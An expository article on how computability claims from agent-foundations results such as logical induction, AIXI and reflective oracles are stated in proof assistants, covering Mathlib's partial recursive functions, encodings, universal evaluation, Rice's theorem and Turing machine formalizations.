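# Stating computability claims in proof assistants for agent-foundations results

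## What agent-foundations results claim about computation, and what a proof assistant checks

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what idealised reasoners and decision-makers could believe, predict or choose without the usual limits on time and memory. Many of its theorems are about computation. For example, one theorem is that some algorithm can assign sensible probabilities to every sentence of arithmetic, and another is that no algorithm can carry out the policy of a certain ideal agent. On paper, a mathematician can write "computable" in such a theorem and trust readers to fill in the meaning. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules, works only from the definitions it has. Whoever enters the theorem must therefore replace the word with an exact definition, and the literature contains several that are not equivalent.

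### Algorithms, and functions without one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) sets four conditions for an algorithm: the instructions are exact and finite in number, they deliver the result after finitely many steps, a person could in principle carry them out with paper and pencil, and doing so takes no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication meets these conditions. So does the truth-table test, which tries every assignment of true and false to the letters of a logical formula to see whether the formula always comes out true. The test is an algorithm even though a formula with 300 letters needs $2^{300}$ rows, because the conditions don't require it to be practical.

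A function is computable if some algorithm produces its value for every input. In mathematics, a function is any rule or fact that fixes exactly one output for each input, whether or not anybody has a way to find that output. The informal idea of an algorithm, a procedure that can be followed without insight, is too vague for a proof, so Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed an exact replacement in 1936. Turing's was an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and one of Church's was a system of repeated substitution in expressions. These very different definitions pick out the same functions. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that these are all the functions any algorithm could compute. Nobody can prove the thesis outright, because it compares an exact definition with the informal idea of an algorithm.

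Most functions on the natural numbers have no algorithm. A program is a finite string of symbols, so one can put all programs in a numbered list. No such list can contain every set of natural numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computability and Complexity* concludes from this that almost every set of natural numbers is undecidable, meaning that no program correctly answers, for each number, whether it belongs to the set.

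That counting argument shows that such sets exist but doesn't identify one. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Each case has a definite answer, so the function is well defined. Running the program settles the cases where it stops, but if it is still running after a billion steps, the observer doesn't know whether it will stop later. The encyclopedia gives the example of a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops when it finds one. For more than three centuries no mathematician could say whether that machine halts, until Andrew Wiles showed that it never does by proving the theorem. Turing proved that no algorithm answers all such questions, because any supposed halting-tester could be used to build a program that it gets wrong.

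The halting problem is undecidable because no single algorithm gives the right answer for every program. For any one program, an algorithm that prints the right answer trivially exists, since either the one that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" will do, but it is hard to know which. Mathematicians call a claim uniform when it is about one algorithm that works for every case, so the halting problem has no uniform solution.

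### Four objects and the claims about them

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted, and revises them day by day. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats these probabilities as market prices, where a share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true. A "deductive process" releases more established sentences over time. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader with a fast enough strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The main theorem is that every deductive process has a computable sequence of prices that meets this condition. Arbital's explainer *Logical Induction (incomplete)* warns against expecting practical software from this result, because the computer is hypothetical, with no fixed limit on its memory or running time.

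Solomonoff's prior, introduced in 1964, is a rule for weighing possible data before seeing any. It gives each finite string the probability that a universal machine, one able to run any program, prints something beginning with that string when its input is random bits. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) states that the prior is not computable but is lower semicomputable, meaning a program can approach each value from below through a never-decreasing sequence of rational numbers.

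AIXI is Marcus Hutter's ideal reinforcement learner. It receives an observation and a reward in each round, then picks the action with the highest expected future reward, weighting a vast class of possible environments by a variant of Solomonoff's prior. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine underlies the prior. They also show that some agent that comes within some margin ε of the best value is limit computable, which means that a program can print a sequence of guesses that converges on the right answer, with no signal when the guesses are final. Their abstract states that AIXI itself is not limit computable, but their tables give AIXI a lower bound that strong only under an older definition of how the agent values its future. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the abstract's claim in a footnote without this qualification.

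The last object is a kind of oracle, an outside function that a program may query whether or not any algorithm computes it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers one that answers questions such as "is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may query the same oracle. A machine could ask what it is about to do and then do the opposite, which could create a liar paradox. A reflective oracle avoids this by answering some questions at random. If it flips a fair coin for such a machine, the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer is wrong. The paper proves that a reflective oracle exists but gives no method for finding one, as *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out. That later paper proves that some reflective oracle is limit computable and that none is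 computable.

### The forms the claims take

The theorem about logical inductors has the form "a computable X exists", which is usually proved by describing a program and showing that it has the required property. Garrabrant and colleagues state that for each deductive process there is a computable price sequence. Their proof describes a single construction that works for any process, but the theorem as stated does not say that one program turns every process into its prices. A faithful transcription of the theorem is therefore weaker than what the proof establishes.

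"No computable X exists" is harder to state than a positive result because it covers every possible program. A positive result can often rely on a person recognising a particular algorithm, but a negative result needs a general definition of an algorithm in its statement. For AIXI, the statement must also account for ties. Two actions may have exactly the same value, and either can then be chosen, so several policies count as AIXI and the theorem has to show that none of them is computable.

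*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several strengths of the claim that "X can be approximated". If a function is estimable, a program can compute it to any precision the user chooses. If it is lower semicomputable, each approximation is a lower bound, but in general the user never learns how far below the true value it lies. If it is limit computable, the approximations are guaranteed only to converge eventually. Even the halting problem is limit computable. One can guess "never stops", run the program, and switch to "stops" if it does. The guesses settle on the right answer for every program, but an observer can never be sure that a guess of "never stops" is final. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a 2013 scheme by Hutter and others for assigning probabilities to logical sentences that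 has no computable approximation, even in this weakest sense.

Another form of claim is "X is computable given an oracle". Leike and colleagues use it for policies that a machine can carry out if it may query a reflective oracle. The claim is conditional, and its interest depends entirely on the oracle. With an oracle that answers halting questions, for example, the halting problem takes a single query. The limit computable reflective oracle matters so much to Leike and colleagues because it lets ordinary programs approximate policies that depend on an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues rely on this for a theorem about players in an unknown game. They prove that there are limit computable strategies such that, in any computable multi-player game, each player's strategy comes arbitrarily close to a best response with probability tending to 1. The strategies are quantified before the game, so the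 same strategies work for every such game. If the order were reversed, each game could have its own strategies, and the theorem would be much weaker.

Finally, some claims are that X runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size of the input. This bound depends on how size is measured. Complexity theorists usually count a number's digits, so 1,000,000 has size 7. Garrabrant and colleagues use the day number itself as the size, so a trader whose time bound is the square of the size can take a trillion steps on day 1,000,000, where the digit convention would allow 49. The polynomial limit applies only to the traders. The logical inductor that has to withstand them is computable, but its inventors say it uses its resources inefficiently. The theorem therefore needs two notions of computability, which a formal version has to distinguish.

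### What a proof assistant checks

The best-known proof assistants include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL4. *AIProver* (2026) summarises Lean as representing theorems as types and proofs as terms, or expressions, of those types. An expression's type is the kind of thing it stands for. The expression `7` has type `Nat`, the natural numbers, and a function that takes one natural number to another has type `Nat → Nat`. Similarly, the proposition `2 + 2 = 4` is a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, Lean checks that the expression has the stated type, which a machine can do mechanically.

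A small program called the kernel does this checking. A human, a search procedure or a language model can produce the proof by any method, because a sound kernel rejects any invalid proof. Isabelle and HOL4 use a different logic and don't treat proofs as expressions in this way, but they also pass every inference through a small trusted core.

Definitions are another matter. A definition attaches a name to an expression, and the kernel confirms that the expression makes sense as an object of its type. The name is for human readers. Here are two lines that Lean accepts:

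```lean
def IsComputable (f : Nat → Nat) : Prop := ∃ g : Nat → Nat, ∀ n, g n = f n
theorem every_function (f : Nat → Nat) : IsComputable f := ⟨f, fun _ => rfl⟩
```

The first line defines `f` as computable if some `g` agrees with it on every input. Here `g` can be any function of type `Nat → Nat`, including the one that solves the halting problem, though a hurried reader might take it for a program that computes `f`. The second line takes `g` to be `f` itself and concludes that every function is computable. The proof is correct, but if "computable" is read in its usual sense, the theorem contradicts Turing's result that no program solves the halting problem.

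Misleading definitions can be easy to miss. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, imagines a library where `IsPrime` means "prime and greater than 3". The library can correctly prove that every such number leaves remainder 1 or 5 on division by 6, but a reader who trusts the name would wrongly conclude that this also holds for 2 and 3. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), an account of automatic formalization in Lean, reports a real case in which a generated file compiled even though it defined a congruent number, a notion from number theory, simply as `True`. The standard library's conventions can also mislead. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below zero, so `3 - 5` equals `0`, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found several benchmark problems whose meaning this convention had silently changed.

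The obvious way to fix the two lines above is to require that `g` come from a program, which means defining "program". In *Formalizing computability theory via partial recursive functions*, Carneiro (2018) explains that mathematicians can ordinarily stay "formally ambiguous" about computability, since the three or four competing definitions are equivalent and most proofs work with any of them. A formalizer has to pick one definition, and also an encoding that represents machines, strings and other objects as natural numbers. A bad encoding can break the theory. Carneiro's example assigns even numbers to the machines that halt and odd numbers to the rest, so that checking the last digit solves the halting problem.

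For functions from natural numbers to natural numbers, the choice among definitions of computability is largely a matter of convenience, given a reasonable encoding. Agent foundations deals with probabilities and expected rewards, which are real numbers, and the definitions in use for real-valued functions are not equivalent. Leike and colleagues count a real-valued function $f$ as computable if one program can list every true statement of the form $f(x) > q$, for rational $q$, and another can list every true statement of the form $f(x) < q$. Leike and Hutter require a program that decides, for any $x$ and $q$, whether $f(x) > q$.

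Let $f(x)$ be $2^{-t}$ if program number $x$ halts after exactly $t$ steps, and 0 if it never halts. We can find $f(x)$ to within a thousandth by running the program for ten steps. If it has halted, we know the value exactly, and if it hasn't, the value is at most $2^{-11}$, so 0 is close enough. The same method works for any precision, so $f$ is computable in the first sense. But deciding whether $f(x) > 0$ is the halting problem, so $f$ is not computable in the second. Leike and Hutter remark in a footnote that their results also hold under a slightly different definition, which may be enough for readers of a paper. Wyeth and colleagues prefer to call functions like this one "estimable" because they consider "computable" ambiguous. In a proof assistant, "f is computable" can be proved under the first definition and refuted under the second, so the formal statement has to specify which one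 it uses.

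## Computable functions as partial recursive functions

In Mathlib, the main mathematics library of Lean, a claim that a function is computable usually uses the property `Computable`, which Carneiro defined. Carneiro started from the logician Stephen Kleene's definition, which takes a few basic functions on the natural numbers and builds more from them by composition, recursion and unbounded search. Turing machines are the standard starting point, but they need a lot of tedious encoding before anyone can prove much about them.

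### From other types to natural numbers

Textbook versions of Kleene's functions take any number of arguments. Carneiro's take exactly one, so a function of two numbers needs them packed into a single number. The pairing function does this:

$$\langle a,b\rangle = \begin{cases} b^2+a & \text{if } a<b\\ a^2+a+b & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The pair (0, 0) gets the number 0, the three pairs whose larger entry is 1 get the numbers 1 to 3, the five pairs whose larger entry is 2 get 4 to 8, and so on, so that every number belongs to exactly one pair. For example, ⟨2, 3⟩ = 9 + 2 = 11. To unpack 11, take the whole part of its square root, which is 3, and subtract 3² to leave a remainder of 2. Since 2 is smaller than 3, the pair is (2, 3). If the remainder had been 3 or more, the first entry would have been 3, and the second would have been the remainder minus 3.

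A class called `Encodable` represents elements of other types as natural numbers. A type `α` in this class comes with a function `encode` into the natural numbers, a function `decode` back, and a proof that decoding undoes encoding. Some numbers may not encode anything, so `decode` returns a value of type `Option α`, which is either `some a`, for an element `a` of `α`, or `none`. `Option α` has its own encoding, where `none` is 0 and `some a` is one more than the code of `a`. The code of `some (2,3)` is therefore 12, and Lean can run `encode` and print that number.

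The empty list has code 0. Any other list has code ⟨a, b⟩ + 1, where a is its first element and b is the code of the remaining list. So [3] has code ⟨3, 0⟩ + 1 = 13, [2, 3] has ⟨2, 13⟩ + 1 = 172, [1, 2, 3] has 29,586, and [0, 1, 2, 3] has 875,331,397. Each extra element roughly squares the code, and Carneiro notes that this makes the encoding poorly suited to complexity theory. The size of a code doesn't matter for computability.

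Lean derives a type's encoding from how the type is built, and always produces the same one. This matters because two encodings of the same type can differ by an uncomputable rearrangement of the numbers, and a proof that switched between them would not establish computability.

An encoding could also make functions look simpler than they are. Carneiro guards against this with primitive recursive functions, which can be computed using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before the loop starts, so the computation always halts. Addition, multiplication and powers are primitive recursive, while the Ackermann function is computable but not primitive recursive. A function from one encoded type to another counts as primitive recursive if the function on numbers that decodes the input, applies the original function and encodes the result is primitive recursive.

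As a safeguard, the class `Primcodable` requires a certain function from numbers to numbers to be primitive recursive. The function decodes n and encodes the result, returning 0 if n decodes to nothing and otherwise one more than the code of the decoded element. According to Mathlib's documentation page *The primitive recursive functions*, requiring `encode` and `decode` themselves to be primitive recursive would be circular, because "primitive recursive" has no meaning for a new type until the type has an encoding.

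If each program in the type of halting programs keeps its ordinary program number, the composite returns 0 exactly for the programs that never halt. Computing it would solve the halting problem, so this encoding fails the test. However, the test doesn't rule out Carneiro's example of an encoding that gives even numbers to halting machines and odd numbers to the rest, because the composite is n + 1 if every number is a code.

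A type with an encoding has only countably many elements, so the rationals qualify, but the real numbers and the type of all functions from ℕ to ℕ don't. If `f` is real-valued, Lean rejects the expression `Computable f` before anyone attempts a proof. The dispute over what makes a real-valued function computable therefore has to be settled outside this definition, by choosing how rational numbers or programs represent the reals.

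### Values that may not exist

An unbounded search may run forever, but evaluation in Lean always terminates. `Option` can't represent such a search, because `none` is itself an answer, and a search that has found nothing yet is in no position to give one. Carneiro's solution is the type `Part`:

```lean
structure Part (α : Type u) where
  Dom : Prop
  get : Dom → α
```

A value of type `Part α` has two components: a proposition `Dom`, and a function `get` that returns an element of `α` when given a proof of `Dom`. For the run of a program, `Dom` is the proposition that the run halts. We can state this proposition without knowing whether it is true. According to Mathlib's *Partial values of a type*, an `Option` is decidably `none` or `some a`, while the domain of a `Part` doesn't have to be decidable.

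A search for the least n with n² = 49 and a search for the least n with n² = 50 can both be written as expressions of type `Part ℕ`. For the first, `Dom` is the proposition that some n has the square 49, which is true because 7² = 49. Given a proof of this proposition, `get` tests 0, 1, 2 and so on until it reaches 7, and Lean accepts the search because the proof guarantees that it ends. For the second, `Dom` is false, so the proof that `get` requires does not exist and the endless search never starts. The construction needs no new axioms and no change to Lean.

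In classical logic, `Part` and `Option` are equivalent. Every proposition is true or false, so every `Part` either has a value or doesn't, and one can define a function that converts each `Part` to an `Option`. Carneiro points out that this conversion breaks the computational reading of `Part`, because computing it would require deciding whether an arbitrary search succeeds.

### Nat.Partrec and Computable

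A partial function on the natural numbers, written `ℕ →. ℕ` in Lean, returns a `Part ℕ`. The published version of the paper, Carneiro (2019), defines the partial recursive functions with eight clauses. The table uses current Mathlib names, and f and g in it stand for functions already known to be partial recursive.

| Clause | Function that it admits |
|---|---|
| `zero` | n ↦ 0 |
| `succ` | n ↦ n + 1 |
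| `left` | ⟨a, b⟩ ↦ a |
| `right` | ⟨a, b⟩ ↦ b |
| `pair` | n ↦ ⟨f(n), g(n)⟩ |
| `comp` | n ↦ f(g(n)) |
| `prec` | the h with h⟨a, 0⟩ = f(a) and h⟨a, n+1⟩ = g⟨a, ⟨n, h⟨a, n⟩⟩⟩ |
| `rfind` | a ↦ the least n with f⟨a, n⟩ = 0 |

`Nat.Partrec f` holds if f can be built from these clauses. Only `rfind` can turn total functions into one that is not total, since its result has no value at a when f⟨a, n⟩ is never 0. Without `rfind`, and stated for total functions, the clauses give exactly the primitive recursive functions.

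Carneiro proves that adding a clause for unpacking pairs to the textbook definition doesn't enlarge the class of functions it defines. Unpacking involves a square root. When n goes up by one, the whole part of its square root either stays the same or goes up by one, so a simple recursion computes it. The textbook clauses also suffice for the rest.

For a partial function f between any two `Primcodable` types, `Partrec f` means that `Nat.Partrec` holds of the function that decodes a number, applies f and encodes the result. Mathlib's *The partial recursive functions* defines `Computable f` for a total function f as `Partrec` applied to f viewed as a partial function. Every function satisfies the misleading `IsComputable` of the previous section, but a proof of `Computable f` has to build f from the eight clauses of `Nat.Partrec`, which is impossible for most functions.

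In practice nobody goes back to the clauses. Mathlib has lemmas for common operations, and a proof combines them. Here is one for the function that squares a number and adds 1:

```lean
import Mathlib.Computability.Partrec

example : Computable fun k : ℕ => k * k + 1 :=
  (Primrec.nat_add.comp
    (Primrec.nat_mul.comp Primrec.id Primrec.id)
    (Primrec.const 1)).to_comp
```

The proof is longer than the function k * k + 1 but has the same structure. The lemma `Primrec.id` states that the function returning its own input is primitive recursive, and the proof uses it twice, once for each factor of k * k. `Primrec.nat_mul` states that multiplication is primitive recursive. `Primrec.const 1` covers the constant 1, and `Primrec.nat_add` covers adding it to the product. Finally, `to_comp` applies the theorem that every primitive recursive function is computable.

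Functions defined by recursion take more thought. Jia Ming (2020), in *more primrec examples?*, posted a short proof for the factorial on Zulip, the chat forum of Lean's users and developers. Its core is the term `prec1 1 (mul'.comp (pair right (succ.comp left)))`, which describes a loop that starts at 1. In each round the loop body takes the pair ⟨y, y!⟩, adds 1 to the left entry and multiplies the result by the right entry, which gives (y+1)!. The term only establishes that some function can be built from the clauses, so the rest of the proof shows by induction that this function agrees with Mathlib's factorial on every input.

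### A program that runs all programs

`Nat.Partrec` is a property of functions, but agent foundations also needs programs that other programs can take as input. Carneiro defines these by turning the clauses of `Nat.Partrec` into a data type, `Code`. A `Code` is a finite expression built from eight constructors, whose names are nearly the same as those of the clauses. The function `eval` takes a code and an input and returns a `Part ℕ`. A function is partial recursive exactly when it equals `eval c` for some code `c`.

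Each code also has a number, and every natural number is the number of exactly one code. In Carneiro's paper, `zero`, `succ`, `left` and `right` have the numbers 0 to 3. The composition of two codes with numbers p and q has the number 4⟨p, q⟩ + 5, and similar formulas cover the other constructors. For example, the code `comp succ succ`, which adds 2 to its input, has the number 4⟨1, 1⟩ + 5 = 17.

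The next step is to prove that `eval` is partial recursive as a function of both the program and its input. That would make it universal, meaning that a single program can run every other. A direct proof by recursion on codes fails because each stage would have to produce a function, and functions have no encoding. Carneiro avoids this problem with a second evaluator, `evaln`, which takes an extra number k as fuel. It returns `some x` if the program produces x before the fuel runs out, and `none` otherwise, so it always halts.

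Mathlib's *Gödel Numbering for Partial Recursive Functions* lists the theorems relating the two evaluators, `eval` and `evaln`. Any result `evaln` returns is also the result of `eval`. If `eval` returns a result, `evaln` returns the same one for some amount of fuel k, and increasing k never changes or removes it. The fuel limits the size of the inputs at every stage of the run and goes down by one only when a program calls itself again, in another round of recursion or search, so k doesn't count steps.

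For a fixed k and program, `evaln` can return an answer on only finitely many inputs, so a finite list can record all its results. Lists, unlike functions, have an encoding. The list for a given k and program depends only on the lists for the program's parts with the same k and the list for the same program with k − 1. A recursion can therefore compute these lists one after another, which makes `evaln` primitive recursive. `eval` can be computed by trying k = 0, 1, 2 and so on until `evaln` returns an answer. This is one unbounded search over a primitive recursive function, so `eval` is partial recursive.

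The universal function also provides a proper "if", which the eight clauses lack. Suppose a program should run f when n = 0 and g otherwise. The usual approach is recursion on n, with f as the starting case and g as the later ones. But `prec` is strict, meaning that h⟨a, 1⟩ has a value only if h⟨a, 0⟩ does. If f runs forever on a, so does the whole program, even when n = 1 and the result of f is irrelevant. With codes, the program can choose between the number of f and the number of g, which always halts, and `eval` then runs only the chosen program.

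`Part` also doesn't allow one to run two searches side by side and take whichever finishes first. For partial recursive functions, `evaln` makes this possible, because a program can give both computations 1 unit of fuel, then 2, then 3, and stop as soon as one returns a value. Carneiro uses this to prove Post's theorem. If one program halts exactly on the inputs that have some property, and another halts exactly on the inputs that lack it, then running both side by side decides the property.

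### Programs that refer to themselves

Three classic theorems now take only a few lines each. The fixed-point theorem states that for any computable function f from programs to programs, some program c behaves the same as f(c). Whether f inserts a delay into every program, swaps its outputs or scrambles it completely, f leaves some program's behaviour unchanged.

The proof builds c. Let g(x, y) be the result of running program x on its own number, reading the output as a program, and running that program on y. Since `eval` is partial recursive, some program ĝ computes g. Write ĝ[x] for the program that is ĝ with its first input fixed at x. Mathlib's name for this operation is `curry`, and it is primitive recursive. Let F be the function that takes x to f(ĝ[x]), let F̂ be a program for F, and let c be ĝ[F̂]. When c runs on n, it first runs F̂ on its own number, and the output is f(ĝ[F̂]),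 which is f(c). It then runs f(c) on n. So

$$\mathrm{eval}\;c\;n = g(\hat F, n) = \mathrm{eval}\;(f(c))\;n.$$

A second version, labeled Kleene's second recursion theorem in Mathlib, is more useful for agents. For any partial recursive function f of a program and a number, some program c satisfies `eval c = f c`. One can therefore write a program as though it could use its own source code as data.

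In a prisoner's dilemma between programs, each player receives the number of the other's code and outputs 1 to cooperate or 0 to defect. A programmer who wants an agent that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can't type the agent's own number into its code, because that number depends on the whole text, including the typed number. Let f(c, n) be 1 if n is the number of c and 0 otherwise. Since f is computable, the theorem gives a program c that outputs 1 on its own number and 0 on every other.

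The theorem doesn't guarantee that the resulting agent halts. For example, let f(c, n) be the output of program c on input n, plus 1. By the theorem, some program c satisfies `eval c n = eval c n + 1` for every n. No number equals itself plus 1, so c never produces an output. For the same reason, an agent that simulates itself in order to do something different never acts. The equation causes no contradiction in Lean because both sides are values of type `Part ℕ` whose domain is false. Anyone who uses the theorem to define an agent has to prove separately that the agent always produces an action. Reflective oracles are designed to give a self-simulating agent an answer, but using them requires a version of the theorem for programs with oracles.

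Rice's theorem limits what a program can decide about the behaviour of other programs, such as whether they output 0 on every input. It does not concern properties of their text, such as whether they contain fewer than a hundred symbols. Let C be a set of partial functions, and suppose that some program decides, for each code, whether the function that code computes is in C. Then if C contains one partial recursive function, it contains all of them.

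The proof uses the second fixed-point theorem to get a program c that checks whether its own behaviour is in C, then acts like g if it is and like f if it isn't. If the behaviour of c is in C, c behaves like g, so g is in C. If it isn't, c behaves like f, which is in C, a contradiction. The program c needs an "if" with branches that may run forever, so the proof depends on the repair described above.

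The statement printed in Carneiro's paper is false as written because it omits the condition that f and g be partial recursive. For example, let C be the set of all partial recursive functions. Every code computes a function in C, so a program that always returns "yes" decides whether a code's function is in C, but C contains no uncomputable functions. The Lean statement in Mathlib's *Computability theory and the halting problem* includes the condition for both functions, and Lean would have rejected the proof without it.

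The agent that cooperates with its copies recognises them by comparing their numbers with its own, so it defects against a program that behaves identically but is written differently. A better agent might cooperate with every program that behaves as it does, but by Rice's theorem no program can recognise exactly those programs.

The undecidability of halting follows at once. Fix an input n, and let C be the set of partial functions that have a value at n. The constant function 0 is in C and the function with no values at all isn't, so no program can decide membership in C. In Lean the theorem reads:

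```lean
theorem halting_problem (n : ℕ) :
    ¬ComputablePred fun c : Code => (c.eval n).Dom
```

`ComputablePred` is the version of `Computable` for yes-or-no properties. The halting theorem introduces the input n before the negation, so it proves that halting is undecidable for each fixed input, such as 0. This is stronger than the usual statement that halting is undecidable over all programs and inputs together. A negative result about AIXI can take the same form.

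### What the development costs to build and use

Carneiro reports 3,340 lines of Lean in four files:

| File | Lines |
|---|---|
| `primrec` (primitive recursive functions) | 1,338 |
| `partrec` (partial recursive functions) | 730 |
| `partrec_code` (codes, `eval` and `evaln`) | 918 |
| `halting` (Rice's theorem, halting and related results) | 354 |

Most of the longest file is lemmas for use in other people's proofs, like those about addition and multiplication used above. The proofs of the famous theorems are shorter.

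`Computable` doesn't support dependent functions, whose output type varies with the input. For example, Lean has a type of vectors of length n for each n, and each of these types has an encoding. But `Computable` doesn't apply to a function that takes n and returns a vector of length n, because it requires a fixed output type. Users can instead return a list and prove separately that its length is right, or return an `Option` and let the function fail on bad input. Carneiro sketched an extension for families of types but left it out because it added complexity and had no compelling use.

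Park raised a deeper complaint on Zulip that January (*Oracle Computability Theory*, 2026). Park had redone many of Mathlib's constructions while formalizing the Kleene-Post theorem, a result about computation with oracles. The example was `foldl`, which runs through a list and applies a function f at each element. Mathlib proves that if f is primitive recursive, then so is the function that folds f over a list. Often one needs a stronger result, that some primitive recursive function takes a program for f and returns a program for the fold. Mathlib's proof contains a recipe for such a program, but Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so one can learn from the proof that a program exists but not which program it built. To get the stronger result, one has to repeat the construction outside the proof. Park writes down an explicit code first and then proves what it does, and reports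 that the stronger result then takes almost no extra work.

Carneiro replied to Park that the library already mostly follows this principle. He explained that the early lemmas don't because `Code` isn't defined yet, and that it comes so late because the original goal was to prove the undecidability of halting. Park asked for an example where the stronger property follows easily from the weaker one, and Carneiro answered only in general terms. This explains how the library came to be this way, but the buried constructions are still hard to use.

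The complaint matters for agent foundations because Park's two properties differ in the same way that the theorem about logical inductors, as stated, differs from its uniform version. Closure lemmas alone don't prove the uniform version.

Mathlib's users have also asked for years for a tactic, a program that writes parts of a proof, to handle the routine work. In November 2023, Palalansoukî complained in *Automating proofs for computability* that many computability proofs are unreadable and proposed automating them, as Mathlib does for continuity. The only reply was that nobody was working on that part of the library and that Palalansoukî was free to do it.

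A year later Kjos-Hanssen (2024), in *by decide implies Computable*, asked whether a tactic could prove that k·k + 1 is computable without any attention to the definition. Carneiro said this was possible but that the tactic would be very hard to write, since it would basically have to translate all of Lean into partial recursive functions. Yannick Forster, who had worked on such a tactic for Coq (now Rocq), said that it had worked "well-ish" and that a Lean version would be a major project.

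In May 2025, Palalansoukî suggested a shortcut in *(Partial) Church's thesis*, an axiom that every function for which Lean can generate executable code is `Computable`. Mathlib's developers turned it down. The library doesn't accept new axioms, and one participant pointed out that this one would be false, since Lean can also generate code for definitions that loop forever. Carneiro again recommended a tactic. Mathlib's 2026 documentation still lists dozens of lemmas, one for each kind of operation, for users to combine.

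AI provers may make the missing tactic less of an obstacle. Mathlib had no proof that every function computed by its Turing machines is `Computable`, which requires the kind of long, fiddly argument users complain about. Morrison posed the full equivalence as a challenge in *General recursive equals Turing computable*, and two AI systems, ByteDance's Seed Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle, each solved it on June 22, 2026.

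## Turing machines, lambda terms and running time

The eight clauses of `Nat.Partrec` define which functions are computable, but they contain no notion of a step, so they don't define running time. Turing machines and lambda terms compute by repeating one small operation, and we can count the repetitions. Much of the agent-foundations literature also states its results in terms of Turing machines, so a formal version that uses partial recursive functions has to connect the two models.

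### A Turing machine written out in full

Mathlib's *Turing machine tapes* defines the tape of a Turing machine as a row of cells, infinite in both directions, with the blank symbol in all but finitely many of them. Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *CSLib*, introduce a Lean library that aims to be for computer science what Mathlib is for mathematics, and its machines are simple enough to print. Leaving out the conditions that keep the alphabet and the set of states finite, CSLib's *Single-Tape Turing Machines* has this definition:

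```lean
structure SingleTapeTM (Symbol : Type) where
  State : Type
  q₀ : State
  tr : State → Option Symbol → Stmt Symbol × Option State
```

The machine starts in state `q₀` with its head on the first symbol of the input. The function `tr` takes the current state and the symbol under the head, where `none` stands for a blank. It returns a symbol to write, an optional move to the left or right, and the next state, where `none` means the machine halts. A configuration is a state together with a tape, and the function `step` turns each configuration into the next one. The machine outputs a string if repeated steps lead to a halted configuration with that string on the tape and the head at its left end.

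Here is a machine that adds 1 to a binary number written with its units digit first.

| State | Symbol read | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry | 1 | 0 | right | carry |
| carry | 0 or blank | 1 | left | back |
| back | 0 or 1 | the same symbol | left | back |
| back | blank | blank | right | halt |

On the input 111, which is 7, the machine turns the three 1s into 0s, writes a 1 in the blank cell after them, moves back to the left end and halts. The tape then holds 0001, which is 8, and the run takes eight steps. If the input begins with k ones, the run takes 2k + 2 steps.

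A Lean proof of this uses induction to show that after j rounds of the first loop, the head is on cell j, the first j cells hold 0 and the others are unchanged. The second loop needs its own induction, and both inductions need lemmas about how writes and moves change the tape. Adding 1 is one of the eight clauses in the definition of partial recursive functions, so it needs no proof there.

The second loop only moves the head to where the next machine starts, so that running the machine twice adds 2. Larger programs also have to copy data, mark places on the tape and keep scratch work separate from other data, and each of these tasks needs an invariant. Gäher and Kunze (2021), in *Mechanising Complexity Theory*, report that Forster and others wrote a 19,000-line Rocq framework for programming Turing machines, used it to verify a universal machine, and then called the model "inherently infeasible"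 for formal work on computability or complexity.

### Mathlib's stack machines

Most of Mathlib's machine programming is done without a tape. Mathlib defines three machine languages and translates programs from the most convenient, TM2, down to the most basic, TM0. Google DeepMind's *Turing Machines, Busy Beaver version* points out that a TM0 instruction either writes or moves but never does both, so the machine above would need extra states. TM1 is a richer language for the same kind of tape. TM2 has no tape, according to Mathlib's *Turing machines*. It uses a finite collection of stacks, and a program can push a symbol onto a stack, look at the top symbol or pop it off.

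The TM1 simulation of a TM2 program stores the stacks side by side on one tape, so each cell holds one symbol from every stack. For each stack operation, the head starts at the bottom, moves to the top of the relevant stack, makes the change and returns. If the input has m symbols and the program takes k steps, no stack grows longer than m + k, so the simulation takes on the order of (m + k)k steps. For example, a run of 1,000 steps on 1,000 symbols takes about two million steps to simulate, up to a constant factor.

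Mathlib's *Modelling partial recursive functions using Turing machines* then builds a TM2 program for every partial recursive function. It starts from a second language of codes, which has only seven operations and uses lists of numbers as input and output. Running a code such as `comp f g` means running `g` and then running `f` on the result, but a machine has only its current state and its stacks. Mathlib therefore uses continuations to record what remains to be done after the current piece of work. The machine keeps the form of the continuation in its state and the waiting data on a stack. It has four stacks and stores numbers in binary. The main theorem, `tr_eval`, states that the machine reaches a halted state with a given result exactly when the code evaluates to that result.

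For some time this theorem had a gap because the machine's type of states was infinite, and a machine with infinitely many states can compute anything by reading the whole input into its state and looking up the answer. The Mathlib commit *feat(computability/tm_to_partrec): prove finiteness* later proved that each program reaches only finitely many states. *Partrec Code → TM0 Assembly*, from a library outside Mathlib, joins the translations from codes through TM2 and TM1 to a TM0 machine with finitely many states.

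AI provers proved the converse, that every function computed by such a machine is `Computable`, in June 2026 in answer to Morrison's challenge. The proof shows that a single machine step is primitive recursive, so the function can be computed by searching for the first time the machine has halted and then decoding the stack.

### Isabelle, HOL4 and Rocq

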